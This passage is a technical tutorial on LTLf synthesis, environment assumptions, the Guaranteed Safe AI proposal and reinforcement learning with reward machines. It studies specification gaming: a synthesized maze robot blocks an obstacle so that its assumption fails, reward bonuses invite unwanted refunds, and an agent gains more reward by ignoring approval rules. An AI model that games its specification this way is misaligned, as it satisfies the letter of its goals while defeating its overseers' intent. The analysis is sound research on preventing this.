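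The theorem assumes the worst case, in which the environment may set its propositions in any combination at any step. A task can therefore still succeed when its formula is "unrealizable". For example, an agent that waits for approval and then issues the refund succeeds if the supervisor eventually approves. Developers who want a guarantee in such cases have to add assumptions about the environment or weaken the goal.

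### Two exponentials

De Giacomo and Vardi prove that LTLf synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that it can be solved in doubly exponential time and is at least as hard as every other problem solvable in that time.

Building the DFA can take doubly exponential time. Each state of a nondeterministic automaton for the formula records which parts of the formula the rest of the trace must still satisfy. With n parts there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, so this automaton has up to 2ⁿ states. The agent needs a deterministic version, in which each state is the set of states the nondeterministic automaton could be in. That gives up to 2 to the power 2ⁿ states. For n = 5, the nondeterministic automaton has at most 32 states and the DFA at most about 4.3 billion. Solving the game afterwards takes time only linear in the number of DFA states.

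No method can avoid this in general. This limit is proven, because doubly exponential time provably solves problems that singly exponential time can't, whereas the hardness of NP-complete problems depends on an unproved conjecture. Some special cases are easier. Conditional planning, in which an agent must reach a goal state although its actions have uncertain effects, doesn't need the second step and takes only singly exponential time.

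LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete over both finite and infinite traces, but the finite version is much easier in practice because making an automaton deterministic is a textbook procedure for finite traces and notoriously awkward for infinite ones.

Current tools differ mostly in when they build the DFA. Some build all of it, shrink it, and then solve the game. Others explore it from the start state and stop once they have determined the winner. Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool*, take the second approach with a compact encoding of the transitions, and their tool beats the existing ones on their own benchmarks. Li and colleagues combine the two approaches in Cosy, which splits a conjunction into its parts, solves each part, and discards losing states before putting the parts together. They tested it on 3,380 formulas, with 30 minutes and 10 GB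 of memory for each. Cosy solved 3,149 of them, while four earlier tools each solved between 2,169 and 3,000.

These figures probably overstate how well the field's tools perform. Of the 3,380 formulas, 3,200 were randomly generated. Cosy solved 1,590 of the conjunctions, but in 1,031 of those it could answer "unrealizable" as soon as it found one part that was unrealizable by itself, without combining the parts. The structured problems were much harder. Of the 100 formulas based on the game of Nim, Cosy solved 39 and the next-best tool solved 20.

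Even a small amount of arithmetic can also be too much for a tool. In another benchmark from De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, the agent maintains a binary counter and wins by accepting every request to increase it. With eight bits, their program handled 19 of 30 successive goals within an hour on a laptop. With nine bits, which allow only 512 values, it ran out of time before it finished building the DFA for the counter's own rules.

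### When the agent cannot guarantee everything

Ordinary synthesis returns nothing at all for an unrealizable formula, even if the agent could have guaranteed most of what it asks. Several methods published in 2026 treat the formula as a list of separate goals and offer something weaker:

| Method | What holds on every run |
|---|---|
| Multi-property and max-guarantee synthesis | every goal in a set fixed before the run |
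| Max-observation synthesis | goals of at least a certain total value, but not always the same ones |
| Incremental max-observation synthesis | the same, and after every history the highest total that the agent can still ensure |

Weinhuber and colleagues developed the multi-property method. For each state, it records which sets of goals the agent can guarantee from there, not just whether the state is winning. Suppose the refund agent has three goals: (A) eventually issue a refund, (B) never issue a refund before approval, and (C) eventually confirm every request. The agent can't guarantee both A and B. The largest sets it can guarantee are {A, C}, by issuing the refund at once without approval, and {B, C}, which doesn't require a refund.

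Each of these sets contains two of the three goals, so a tool that only counts goals ranks them equally, but the shop values them very differently. Cao and colleagues let the developer give each goal a weight, or require that certain goals be guaranteed whatever happens to the rest. A prohibition like B needs such a guarantee, because otherwise the optimiser can give it up to satisfy another goal.

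Cao and colleagues illustrate their three methods with a robot that should visit five rooms. One path always leads to Room 1. The other leads to a switch, where the environment sends the robot towards either Rooms 2 and 3 or Rooms 4 and 5. Max-guarantee synthesis takes the first path, because Room 1 is the only room it can guarantee in advance. Max-observation synthesis takes the second, which guarantees two rooms, but not which two. If the robot had reached Room 2 and could either continue to Room 3 or turn off towards Rooms 4 and 5, the plain version of max-observation synthesis could take either route, because both provide the two rooms it guaranteed. The incremental version would turn off and visit three rooms in total.

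These distinctions mattered less in the experiments than in the example. Each method solved between 1,005 and 1,060 of the 1,145 unrealizable benchmark formulas, taking at most five minutes per formula on a laptop. Max-observation ensured a higher total than max-guarantee on only 16 formulas.

Weinhuber and colleagues handled games with up to about 100 million states and 17 goals, which took about 17 minutes. They report speedups of up to a hundredfold over trying the sets of goals one by one, but in their printed results, the hundredfold speedups are on tiny problems that the slower method solved in 0.02 seconds. For games with more than ten million states, the speedup was about 1.6 to 9 times.

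Weinhuber and colleagues count several goals as achieved only if they all hold at the same moment, when the agent stops. Cao and colleagues' definition, read literally, lets the goals hold at different moments. Under that reading, an agent that does nothing at step 0 and issues an unapproved refund at step 1 counts as achieving both B, which held after step 0, and A. Cao and colleagues' algorithm is stricter than their definition and checks for a single moment at which all the goals hold.

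### Goals that arrive during a run

People often give an agent new instructions while it is working. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues study incremental synthesis, the problem of finding a new strategy that satisfies the old goal over the whole run, including the steps already taken, and the new goal from the current step onwards.

Suppose the refund agent is working under rule B, no refund before approval, when a manager tells it to issue a refund. If an approval has already arrived, the agent can issue the refund at the next step and satisfy both. If none has, no strategy can guarantee both, and the algorithm reports a conflict. To get this right, it keeps the DFA for rule B in the state it has reached, combines it with a fresh DFA for the new goal, and solves the game from there. An agent that started rule B afresh at the current step would forget the earlier approval and see a conflict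 where there is none. (The formal definition again lets the two goals hold at different moments, and the algorithm again doesn't.)

Keeping the old automata also saves work, since only the new goal has to be translated. In tests with 1,230 goals, all achievable by obvious strategies such as watering the plants every day, the program added 892 before it ran out of time or memory. A version that rewrote and retranslated the old goals each time added 692.

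The algorithm detects conflicts but doesn't resolve them. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest ranking the goals by priority and keeping the highest-ranked ones that the agent can guarantee together. Somebody then has to decide whether the manager's instruction outranks the approval rule, because neither formula specifies its priority.

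## Guarantees that rest on assumptions about the environment

A supervisor who never approves anything defeats every refund agent, which is why the goal F refund ∧ (¬refund U approve) turned out to be unrealizable. Many useful goals depend on the environment in some such way. Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, give the example of a robot that has to patrol two rooms with a door between them. If the door can stay shut for ever, no strategy can guarantee the patrol. Developers therefore write down an assumption A about the environment and look for a strategy that satisfies

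A → G

on every run, where G is the goal. Premise 2, that the environment behaves as assumed, is then the claim that A is true of the world. On a run where A is false, the implication is true whatever the agent does, so a proof of the implication leaves G open there.

For the refund agent, the natural assumption is F approve. On finite runs, however, the implication F approve → (F refund ∧ (¬refund U approve)) is nearly worthless. An agent that decides when the run ends can do nothing at step 0 and then stop, unless an approval happens to arrive at that very step. The trace contains no approval, so F approve is false and the implication is true. The way out is to evaluate the assumption over the infinite trace that continues after the agent has finished, using the prefix quantifiers of LTLf+:

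∃(F approve) → ∃(F refund ∧ (¬refund U approve))

Now the agent can't avoid the task by stopping, and only the supervisor can make the assumption false, so the agent has to wait for an approval and then issue the refund. *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) gives algorithms for goals and assumptions of this form, and for those that must hold on every prefix. The problem is still 2EXPTIME-complete, the same worst-case complexity as without assumptions.

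In this model the agent cannot influence approvals. The problem returns when the agent's actions affect whether A holds. In the patrol example, we might reasonably assume that an automatic door opens again and again, but never while the robot is standing just behind it. A robot that stands there for ever keeps the door shut, which makes the assumption false, so the robot satisfies its specification without patrolling anything.

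### A maze in which blocking wins

Synthesis tools regularly produce strategies like this, according to Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*. Their example is a maze of three columns and two rows, which a robot shares with a moving obstacle:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | robot's goal | | obstacle's goal |
| Lower row | obstacle's goal and starting cell | | robot's goal and starting cell |

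A wall separates the two left cells and another separates the two right cells, so the middle column is the only way between the rows. In each round the obstacle moves first, by at most one cell, and then the robot does the same. Neither can enter an occupied cell. The robot has to visit both of its goals infinitely often. An obstacle that parked in the middle would make this impossible, so the specification assumes that the obstacle visits both of *its* goals infinitely often:

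(GF obstacle-lower-left ∧ GF obstacle-upper-right) → (GF robot-upper-left ∧ GF robot-lower-right)

The runs here are infinite. On a finite run, the assumption would require the obstacle to be in two corners at the last step, so the implication would be trivially true.

The strategy that a designer would have in mind goes like this:

1. Wait in the lower right until the obstacle has moved to the upper row.
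2. Move to the lower middle and wait there until the obstacle reaches the upper right.
3. Move up, and then left to the goal.
4. Return in the same way, with the directions reversed.

The assumption ensures that each wait ends. Robot and obstacle take turns in the middle column, and both keep reaching their goals.

Majumdar and colleagues then gave the problem to slugs, a synthesis tool for GR(1). This fragment of LTL is popular in robotics because tools can solve it in time quadratic in the number of game states. The strategy slugs returned also begins by waiting if the obstacle moves into the middle. Once the obstacle has gone up, though, the robot moves to the lower left corner and stays there forever, so the obstacle can never visit that corner again. If the obstacle doesn't set off at once, the robot moves to the lower middle and stays there, which traps the obstacle in its starting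 corner. In both cases the robot never visits the upper left corner, but the implication is true because the assumption is false.

Majumdar and colleagues tried mazes of five sizes, up to 63 columns or 20 rows, and the standard algorithm returned a blocking strategy every time. Blocking is also much simpler than taking turns. In the widest maze, the blocking strategy had 397 states, while a strategy that let the obstacle through had 14,259, and nothing in the formula A → G favours the larger one. Ehlers and colleagues saw similar behaviour on a 15-by-8 grid. The robot headed for its goal only if it was already close, and from some other positions it went to corner the obstacle.

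### Leaving the assumption possible

The remedy that Majumdar and colleagues propose is an extra condition on strategies, which they call non-conflictingness. At every point of every run that the strategy allows, there must be some continuation, still following the strategy, on which the environment's "infinitely often" assumptions come true. In symbols, let L(f) be the set of infinite runs that strategy f allows, L(A) the set of runs that satisfy those assumptions, and pfx the set of all finite prefixes. Then f is non-conflicting if

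pfx(L(f)) = pfx(L(f) ∩ L(A))

The strategy from slugs fails as soon as the robot settles in the lower left corner, because no continuation brings the obstacle back to that corner. The intended strategy passes because, although it sometimes delays the obstacle, the obstacle can always reach both goals again later.

This condition can't be written as a formula and added to G, because non-conflictingness isn't a property of single runs. Suppose the robot followed an "ambush" strategy instead of the intended one. It would also wait in the lower right for as long as the obstacle stayed in the lower row, but once the obstacle had gone up, it would take the lower left corner and keep it. Both strategies allow the run on which the obstacle and the robot never leave their starting cells. Under the intended strategy, the obstacle could have made the assumption true at any moment of this run by setting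 off, whereas under the ambush strategy, setting off would have let the robot take the corner for good. Nobody could tell from a complete log of the run which strategy the robot was following, because the difference lies in what would have happened if the obstacle had moved.

So the algorithm itself has to change. Majumdar and colleagues' version keeps the quadratic bound, though it took roughly ten times as long as the standard one in their maze experiments. Ehlers and colleagues had earlier modified GR(1) synthesis with a similar aim, requiring that every point have some continuation on which both A and G hold.

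Majumdar and colleagues point out that "some continuation" may be one that the real obstacle can't take. While the robot waits in the lower middle, the obstacle can go on to the upper right, so the strategy counts as non-conflicting. But if the obstacle has to return to the lower left first to recharge its battery, and the model doesn't include batteries, the robot is actually blocking it.

### What counts as an assumption

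The assumption itself can also be at fault. In *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018) count a formula A as an environment assumption only if the environment can enforce it, meaning that some environment strategy makes A true whatever the agent does. The supervisor can enforce ∃(F approve) by approving something. No environment can enforce "the agent eventually issues a refund", because the agent may decline. The assumption about the door also fails, because a robot that stands behind the door makes it false. The assumption in the maze fails because the robot can always shut the obstacle in or occupy one of its corners.

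Testing whether the environment can enforce a formula A means solving the synthesis problem with the roles swapped, which for LTL is just as hard (2EXPTIME-complete). If A passes and the environment follows a strategy that enforces it, the agent can't avoid its task by making A false, so it has to achieve G.

Aminof and colleagues also define the agent's task differently. A strategy for the implication must achieve G on every *run* where A is true. A strategy that achieves G *assuming* A must do so against every *environment strategy* that enforces A. The difference matters on runs where A is true only because the agent happened to go along with it. Here is their example of this, put into the refund agent's terms. The environment moves first and only step 0 counts:

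A: request → refund

G: request → ¬refund

The environment can enforce A only by making no request, because the agent could refuse any request. Against such an environment, G is true whatever the agent does, so every agent strategy achieves G assuming A, including the strategy that always issues a refund at step 0. But this strategy doesn't satisfy A → G, because on the run where a request arrives, A is true and G is false.

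Any strategy that satisfies the implication A → G also achieves G assuming A. The converse fails, as the example shows, but Aminof and colleagues prove that if A passes their test, a strategy of one sort exists exactly when a strategy of the other sort does. Suppose no agent strategy satisfies A → G on every run. Here too, one side or the other can always win, so the environment must have a strategy that makes A true and G false on every run. That strategy enforces A, so the agent has to beat it to achieve G assuming A, and no agent strategy does. A developer can therefore give the implication to an ordinary synthesis tool, as long as A has first passed the test.

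The test rules out many assumptions, though. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) had already discussed the same condition as a guideline for writing specifications and found it rather strong. People and other robots often do their part only if nobody stands in their way, so an assumption that they will do it fails the test. The developer can try to add exceptions, for instance by allowing the door to stay shut while the robot is behind it, so that the robot gains nothing by staying there. But Ehlers and colleagues object that such exceptions can be numerous and hard to find, and that having to list them defeats the purpose of automatic synthesis.

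Software can also propose the assumption. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) presents a method that starts from an unrealizable goal and looks for an assumption, as weak as possible, that makes it realizable. The method first forbids as few environment moves as it can, then requires the environment to make some of the remaining moves again and again if it keeps getting the chance. For the refund goal, requiring this of the move from *waiting* to *approved* would be enough. The result shows the developer what has to be true for a proof to go through, but not whether the supervisor really behaves that way. A developer who accepts the suggestion without checking it has a proof that rests on an assumption chosen because the proof needed it.

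### When the assumption fails

Bloem and colleagues list four aims for a system whose specification includes assumptions, and argue that the implication secures only "Be Correct". Neither maze strategy meets all four:

| Aim | Strategy from slugs | Intended strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Be Correct: achieve G whenever A holds | met, because A never holds | met |
| Don't be Lazy: if A fails, still achieve as much of G as possible | not met: the robot abandons both its goals, though staying in its starting cell would have secured one | not met: if the obstacle halts in the upper middle, the robot waits below it for ever and reaches neither goal |
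| Never Give Up: if nothing can guarantee G, act so that it may still come true | not met: the robot never tries to cross | not met: if the obstacle never leaves its first corner, the robot never crosses, though the way is free |
| Cooperate: let the environment fulfil A, or help it to | not met | met, if the obstacle can take any route |

So non-conflictingness repairs one defect and leaves the others. Bloem and colleagues compared eleven approaches and found none that met all four aims.

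Their example of laziness is a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When one too many arrives, the assumption is false, and the system may stop serving *any* plane without violating its specification. The refund agent has the same problem. Suppose its rules hold on the assumption that the mail service accepts at least one message in three:

A → (approval rule ∧ confirmation rule)

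An outage then releases the agent from both rules, and it may issue refunds that nobody approved. Yet the agent can obey the approval rule without any help from the mail service. The developer should take it out of the implication:

approval rule ∧ (A → confirmation rule)

This only requires the developer to work out which rules need the assumption. GR(1) tools do something similar automatically by requiring the system to keep its safety guarantees at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption. Other methods that Bloem and colleagues survey tolerate a fixed number of violations between periods without any, or let the system break its guarantees only in proportion to how badly the environment breaks the assumptions. All of these methods help when an assumption fails occasionally, but they don't help much if the developer has misunderstood the environment.

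### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

That last possibility is central to a dispute about AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees, as the builders of aircraft and nuclear power plants do. Each guarantee needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and the specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. In the terms used here, the world model corresponds to A and the specification to G. Specifications may be temporal formulas, including probabilistic ones, but needn't be.

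The proposal is demanding because the world model should cover all potential future effects of the system that bear on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from Level 0, where there is no model, to Level 5, where the developer proves the specification for every possible world and so needs no model. The levels in between include black-box simulators trained on data (Level 1), causal models that human experts have fully audited (Level 3) and models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics (Level 4). Engineers already write adequate models by hand for some aircraft and car controllers. For systems that deal with people, economies or ecosystems, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that machine learning will have to produce much of the model, and they acknowledge that learned models are prone to make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations.

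People are especially hard to model, since an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an artificial general intelligence. The suggested solution is to specify a set of possible human behaviours and require the proof to hold for each of them. De Giacomo and Vardi's synthesis game treats the environment in the same way and has the same drawback. A larger set makes the assumption more likely to hold, but it reduces the number of goals the agent can guarantee.

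### Can anyone write the world model?

Critics doubt that an open environment can be modeled adequately. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that formal verification derives guarantees from fully specified rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of them. Even with the rules, a proof about the world would need detailed data about its present state. Dickson's example is the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers could guarantee that its software would run as designed, but not that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't make the software fail.

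In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that the proposal moves the problem without solving it, because the developer now has to show that the world model matches the world. One proposal would require DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and would prefer researchers to study the threats directly.

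Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies to the objection that the world is too complex, one of which is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This calculation is fair, but the bound falls quickly unless ε is very small. With ε = 0.1%, the bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. To keep it at 99% for 1,000 steps, ε must be about one in 100,000, and somebody has to justify that number. ε also depends on where the agent goes. A planner that searches the model for the best-looking strategy will tend to find the places where the model overestimates how well a strategy will work, much as slugs found the gap in the maze's specification.

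Another reply is that an AI system can be very dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that this ability would show that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. This seems right, but the accurate model might exist only in the weights of a neural network, where nobody can audit it. Planning is also easier than verification, because the planner can choose a plan whose results it can predict, while the verifier has to bound the results of anything the system might do.

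The most persuasive reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and writing a world model at least makes them explicit. Testing, for instance, relies on deployment resembling the tests. Other people can read and dispute a written assumption more easily than one implicit in a choice of test cases. This is a good reason to write world models, but it doesn't show that a proof based on one deserves more confidence than the model does.

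Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, answers these critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing that a model can be sound without being exact. A model that only limits a temperature to below 50 degrees can be built without predicting the temperature or knowing all the initial conditions, and a proof based on it is valid as long as the real temperature stays below 50. Formal methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation because it allows everything that can really happen and perhaps more.

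This works well for temperatures. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how to do it for human psychology, and the refund agent example shows why this is hard. Let *misled* be true when the supervisor approves a refund because of a misleading message from the agent, and let the goal include G ¬misled. If nobody knows which messages would mislead this supervisor, a sound model must include the possibility that any message might. The agent can then guarantee G ¬misled only by sending no messages, and a supervisor who waits to be asked will never approve a refund. With a narrower model, the agent could do its job, but the model's soundness would depend on a theory of persuasion that nobody has.

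Ammann also relies on a program that can compare what happens with what the model allows, and switch to a more cautious controller when they disagree. This check is useful because the guarantee is conditional on A, although another comment on the post objects that a real guarantee would make it pointless. The kind of assumption limits what the program can detect. It can detect that a temperature has passed 50 degrees, but never that "the supervisor eventually approves" has failed, because one may not have waited long enough, as Bloem and colleagues observe of all such properties. Adding a deadline would make the failure detectable, but would also make the assumption stronger. Some surprises also come too late for any backup controller to help.

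To reduce that danger, Ammann suggests checking before each step that the backup controller could still bring the system to safety. This is better than only looking a short way ahead for violations. In the overdraft example, looking one hour ahead caught the problem too late, but Ammann's check would stop the agent from queueing the €80, provided that the world model includes the midnight settlement.

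### From power grids to software

The largest attempt to implement the proposal is the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, a British government research funder. Dalrymple designed the programme, and Ammann now directs it. Its original 2024 plan was to show that AI could control physical systems in critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

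The programme has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving so fast that it no longer made sense to pay a team to develop specialised AI. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), moves the £18 million set aside for that work into general tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that a planned second round of projects on physical systems will not go ahead and that £22 million is going to eight cybersecurity projects instead.

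ARIA says it made the change because of the pace of AI progress and the urgency of better cyber defence. It hasn't conceded the point about world models, but the change does move the programme towards environments that are easier to model. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall. Its inputs are packets in a known format, and a proof can cover every possible packet. Success there would be valuable, but it would be little evidence that anyone can model a hospital or an economy well enough.

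Ammann expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to understand and audit. Some of the earlier projects on physical systems are continuing, and they can take a lot of work. ARIA reports that one team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug manufacturers' supply chains in order to model those chains.

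## Training a reinforcement learner on a temporal formula

If a developer can't model the supervisor, the customers and the mail service well enough to prove anything about them, the agent can learn by trial and error instead. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a number called a reward after each step. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to increase its return, the sum of the rewards over a run. Experience replaces the written model, but the developer gets a weaker version of premise 3. At best, the policy satisfies the formula with the highest probability any policy can achieve, and whether it does depends on how the developer turns the formula into rewards.

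### A reward that depends on the past

The natural reward is 1 at the end of the run if the trace satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. The average return is then the probability of satisfying the formula. But this reward depends on the whole trace, while standard learning algorithms assume that a reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

Suppose the refund agent has just issued a refund, and its screen shows only whether a customer is waiting for a refund. Under the confirmation rule, ending the run on the empty screen earns 0 if the agent hasn't yet sent the confirmation and 1 if it has.

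An agent that looks only at the screen can't act well either. If it always ends the run when the screen is empty, it never confirms, and if it always confirms, it never stops. If it confirms with probability 90% and otherwise ends the run, it satisfies the rule in 90% of runs and takes ten more steps on average.

The solution is to run the formula's DFA alongside the environment and show the agent its current state. The agent then learns in a combined process whose states are pairs (q, s), where q is the DFA's state and s the environment's. Writing L for the labelling function and δ for the DFA's transition function, the probability of moving from (q, s) to (q′, s′) after action a is

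P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

An empty screen with the DFA in *owed* is now a different state from an empty screen with the DFA in *clear*. Ending the run gives a reward of 0 in *owed* and 1 in *clear*, whatever happened earlier, so the agent can learn to confirm in *owed* and stop in *clear*.

Planning researchers studied rewards for whole histories in the 1990s, and Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi proved the LTLf version of this result in 2018. Every policy for the combined process corresponds to a policy for the original problem with the same expected return, and vice versa. A program can update the DFA's current state as the run proceeds, without building the combined process in full. However, even a two-state DFA doubles the number of situations the learner must learn about, and some formulas have enormous DFAs.

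In the 2018 scheme, the agent receives the reward at every step where the trace *so far* satisfies the formula. With the confirmation rule, the agent is rewarded for each step it spends in *clear*, so it does best by doing nothing for as long as possible. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) allows for a proposition *Done* that becomes true only when the episode is over. A formula that requires *Done* gives no reward before then.

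### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, generalise the DFA to a machine that outputs the rewards itself. A simple reward machine has a finite set of states U, an initial state u₀, a set of terminal states F, and two functions. One gives the next state from the current state and the set of true propositions, and the other gives a number from the same inputs. Here is a machine for the goal of eventually issuing a refund, and never before approval:

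| State | What happens at this step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | neither approval nor refund | waiting | 0 |
| waiting | approval only | approved | 0 |
| waiting | refund only | violated (terminal) | 0 |
| waiting | approval and refund | refunded (terminal) | 1 |
| approved | no refund | approved | 0 |
| approved | refund | refunded (terminal) | 1 |

A developer could also make this machine give a smaller reward for a refund that needed a second request to the supervisor, whereas a yes-or-no formula can't assign partial rewards. Later work has kept the basic design. *Do It for HER* (2026) starts from formulas about numbers and other data, translates them into LTLf and then into a DFA, and calls a solver at each step to work out which propositions are true.

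Most reinforcement learners treat the reward as a black box. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that somebody wrote the reward function, so the learner may as well use its structure. Their main method does this within Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the return after taking action a when the environment is in s and the machine in u. After each step with reward r, Q-learning moves the estimate towards

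r + γ · max q(s′, u′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next action a′, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent issues a refund in *waiting* and the run ends in a violation. The same step also shows what would have happened in *approved*, where the refund would have earned 1, so the method updates both estimates. With unlimited experience of every action in every state, it still converges to an optimal policy.

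Another method adds small rewards for progress, but a poorly chosen reward can encourage the wrong behavior. A bonus of 0.1 for each move from *owed* to *clear*, for example, would lead the agent to issue unwanted refunds just to confirm them. A known safe form assigns each state a potential Φ and adds γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward, which never changes which policies are optimal. If *clear* has potential 0.1 and *owed* has 0, an agent in *clear* that issues a refund and then confirms it gets the same total discounted bonus as one that waits for two steps.

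### How discounting changes the goal

Discounting multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ for each step the agent waits for it. This keeps the return finite on endless runs and rewards the agent more for finishing sooner. It can also lead the learner to choose a policy that satisfies the formula less often.

Suppose the agent owes a customer a confirmation and can try only one way of sending it. A chat message takes one step and arrives with probability 0.90. A recorded letter takes ten steps and always arrives. With γ = 0.98, their values are:

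- chat message: 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 0.88
- recorded letter: 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

The learner chooses the chat message and violates the rule in one run out of ten. The learning has worked correctly, since this policy maximises the discounted return. The letter gives a higher return only if γ is above about 0.988, and a developer who doesn't know the delays and probabilities in advance can't calculate that threshold.

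On finite runs, the simplest remedy is to set γ to 1, which makes the values 0.90 and 1. But then the agent has no reason to hurry. Suppose it can wait in *owed* without penalty, and confirming is worth 1. The value V of being in *owed* must satisfy V = max(1, V), which holds for 1 and every larger number. A Q-learner that starts with an estimate of 2 for waiting will wait forever, because each wait seems to lead to a state worth 2. A step limit prevents this if the agent can see how many steps remain. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) finds the same kind of ambiguity in several methods for endless runs that set γ to 1 in most states.

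On endless runs, a higher discount factor may not help at all. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give an example that translates as follows. A service has to keep sending confirmations for ever, and the learner receives 1 for each. A reliable system sends one every second step. A faster system sends one at every step, but has a 10% chance of breaking down for good before it starts. With γ = 0.98 the reliable system is worth 1/(1 − γ²), about 25, and the faster one 0.9/(1 − γ), which is 45. With γ = 0.999 the values are about 500 and 900. (The paper says that the learner prefers the faster system whenever it works with probability above 1/2. The exact threshold is 1/(1 + γ), which approaches 1/2 as γ approaches 1.)

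Their remedy, eventual discounting, applies γ only at accepting states and ignores the time between them. The two systems then have values of 50 and 45 at γ = 0.98, in proportion to their probabilities of success. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the highest-value policy's probability of satisfying the formula is at most 2 ln(1/γ) · O below the best possible, where O is the largest number of accepting states that any policy visits, on average, in runs that fail. With γ = 0.99 and O = 5, the shortfall is at most about 10 percentage points. *DeepLTL* (2024) extends the analysis to learners that train on many formulas at once.

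Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, calculates a sufficient discount factor from three averages for the environment: the number of accepting visits before a run gets stuck in failure, the number of other states a run passes through before it settles into success, and the time between accepting visits after that. For a small grid world where these are at most 10, 10 and 1, the sufficient discount factor is 0.95. In the experiments, the learner missed the best policy at 0.9 and found it at 0.99 and 0.995.

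The guarantee covers only finite sets of states and actions, and it requires knowing or bounding the three quantities. Shao suggests bounding the first two by the number of states divided by the smallest transition probability, but this bound is too low for some environments. If a run leaves a loop only after ten heads in a row, it returns to the start about 1,000 times on average, while the suggested bound is about 20.

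Another approach is to change the logic to suit the learner. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) studies formulas whose temporal operators are discounted, so that satisfying "eventually" is worth less the longer it takes. If all the discount factors are the same, a reward machine captures the meaning of such a formula exactly. The learner's preference for the chat message is then correct by definition, which is fine if the formula's author would trade reliability for speed at that rate.

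### Restraining bolts

So far the formula has been the agent's only goal. De Giacomo and colleagues consider an agent that already has its own task and rewards, and an authority that wants to impose rules on it. They named their method after the restraining bolt in *Star Wars*, a device that limits what a droid can do.

The agent and the authority observe different features of the world. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It sees its own position and the locations of people and items, and it receives a reward for each delivery. The bolt's rules are that everybody gets exactly one drink and one snack, and that minors get no alcohol. To evaluate them, the bolt needs to know people's identities and ages and what they have already received, none of which the robot can see. The bolt passes on only the current states of its DFAs and some extra reward. If the bolt has formulas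 φ₁, …, φₘ with rewards r₁, …, rₘ, the agent receives at each step

its own task reward + the sum of rᵢ over every i whose DFA is now in an accepting state.

According to the main theorem, the agent can learn an optimal policy for this total reward from its own features and the DFA states alone. Nobody has to describe how the agent's features relate to the bolt's, because the world, or a simulator, connects them. The same bolt can therefore work on different agents. In the video game Breakout, one agent could move the paddle and another could also shoot, and both learned to clear the columns of bricks from left to right.

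The theorem needs an assumption that the paper doesn't state. The proof drops the bolt's hidden features from the probability of the next step, because the next DFA state depends only on the current DFA state and the next hidden features. But the next hidden features can depend on the current ones. For example, if the guests change seats before every party, whether wine at the first table breaks the rule depends on who is sitting there, and neither the robot's features nor the DFA states include that information. The proof works if, given the DFA states, the agent's features and its action, the hidden features make no further difference to what happens next. The party experiment satisfied this condition because the guests always sat in the same known places.

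Even then, an optimal policy may break the rules. De Giacomo and colleagues promise only that the agent will conform "as much as possible", with no guarantee during or after training. One reason is that the authority may ask for something impossible. Another is that the agent adds the two kinds of reward together. Suppose the refund agent earns 1 for each ticket it closes, and the bolt adds 5 at the end of a run in which no refund came before approval. If the agent can close ten tickets by ignoring the supervisor but only four by waiting for approval, it earns 10 by breaking the rule and 9 by keeping it. If the bolt added 7 instead, keeping the rule would earn 11, and the optimal policy would keep it. The authority has to choose a large enough reward, and De Giacomo and colleagues leave open how to choose it.

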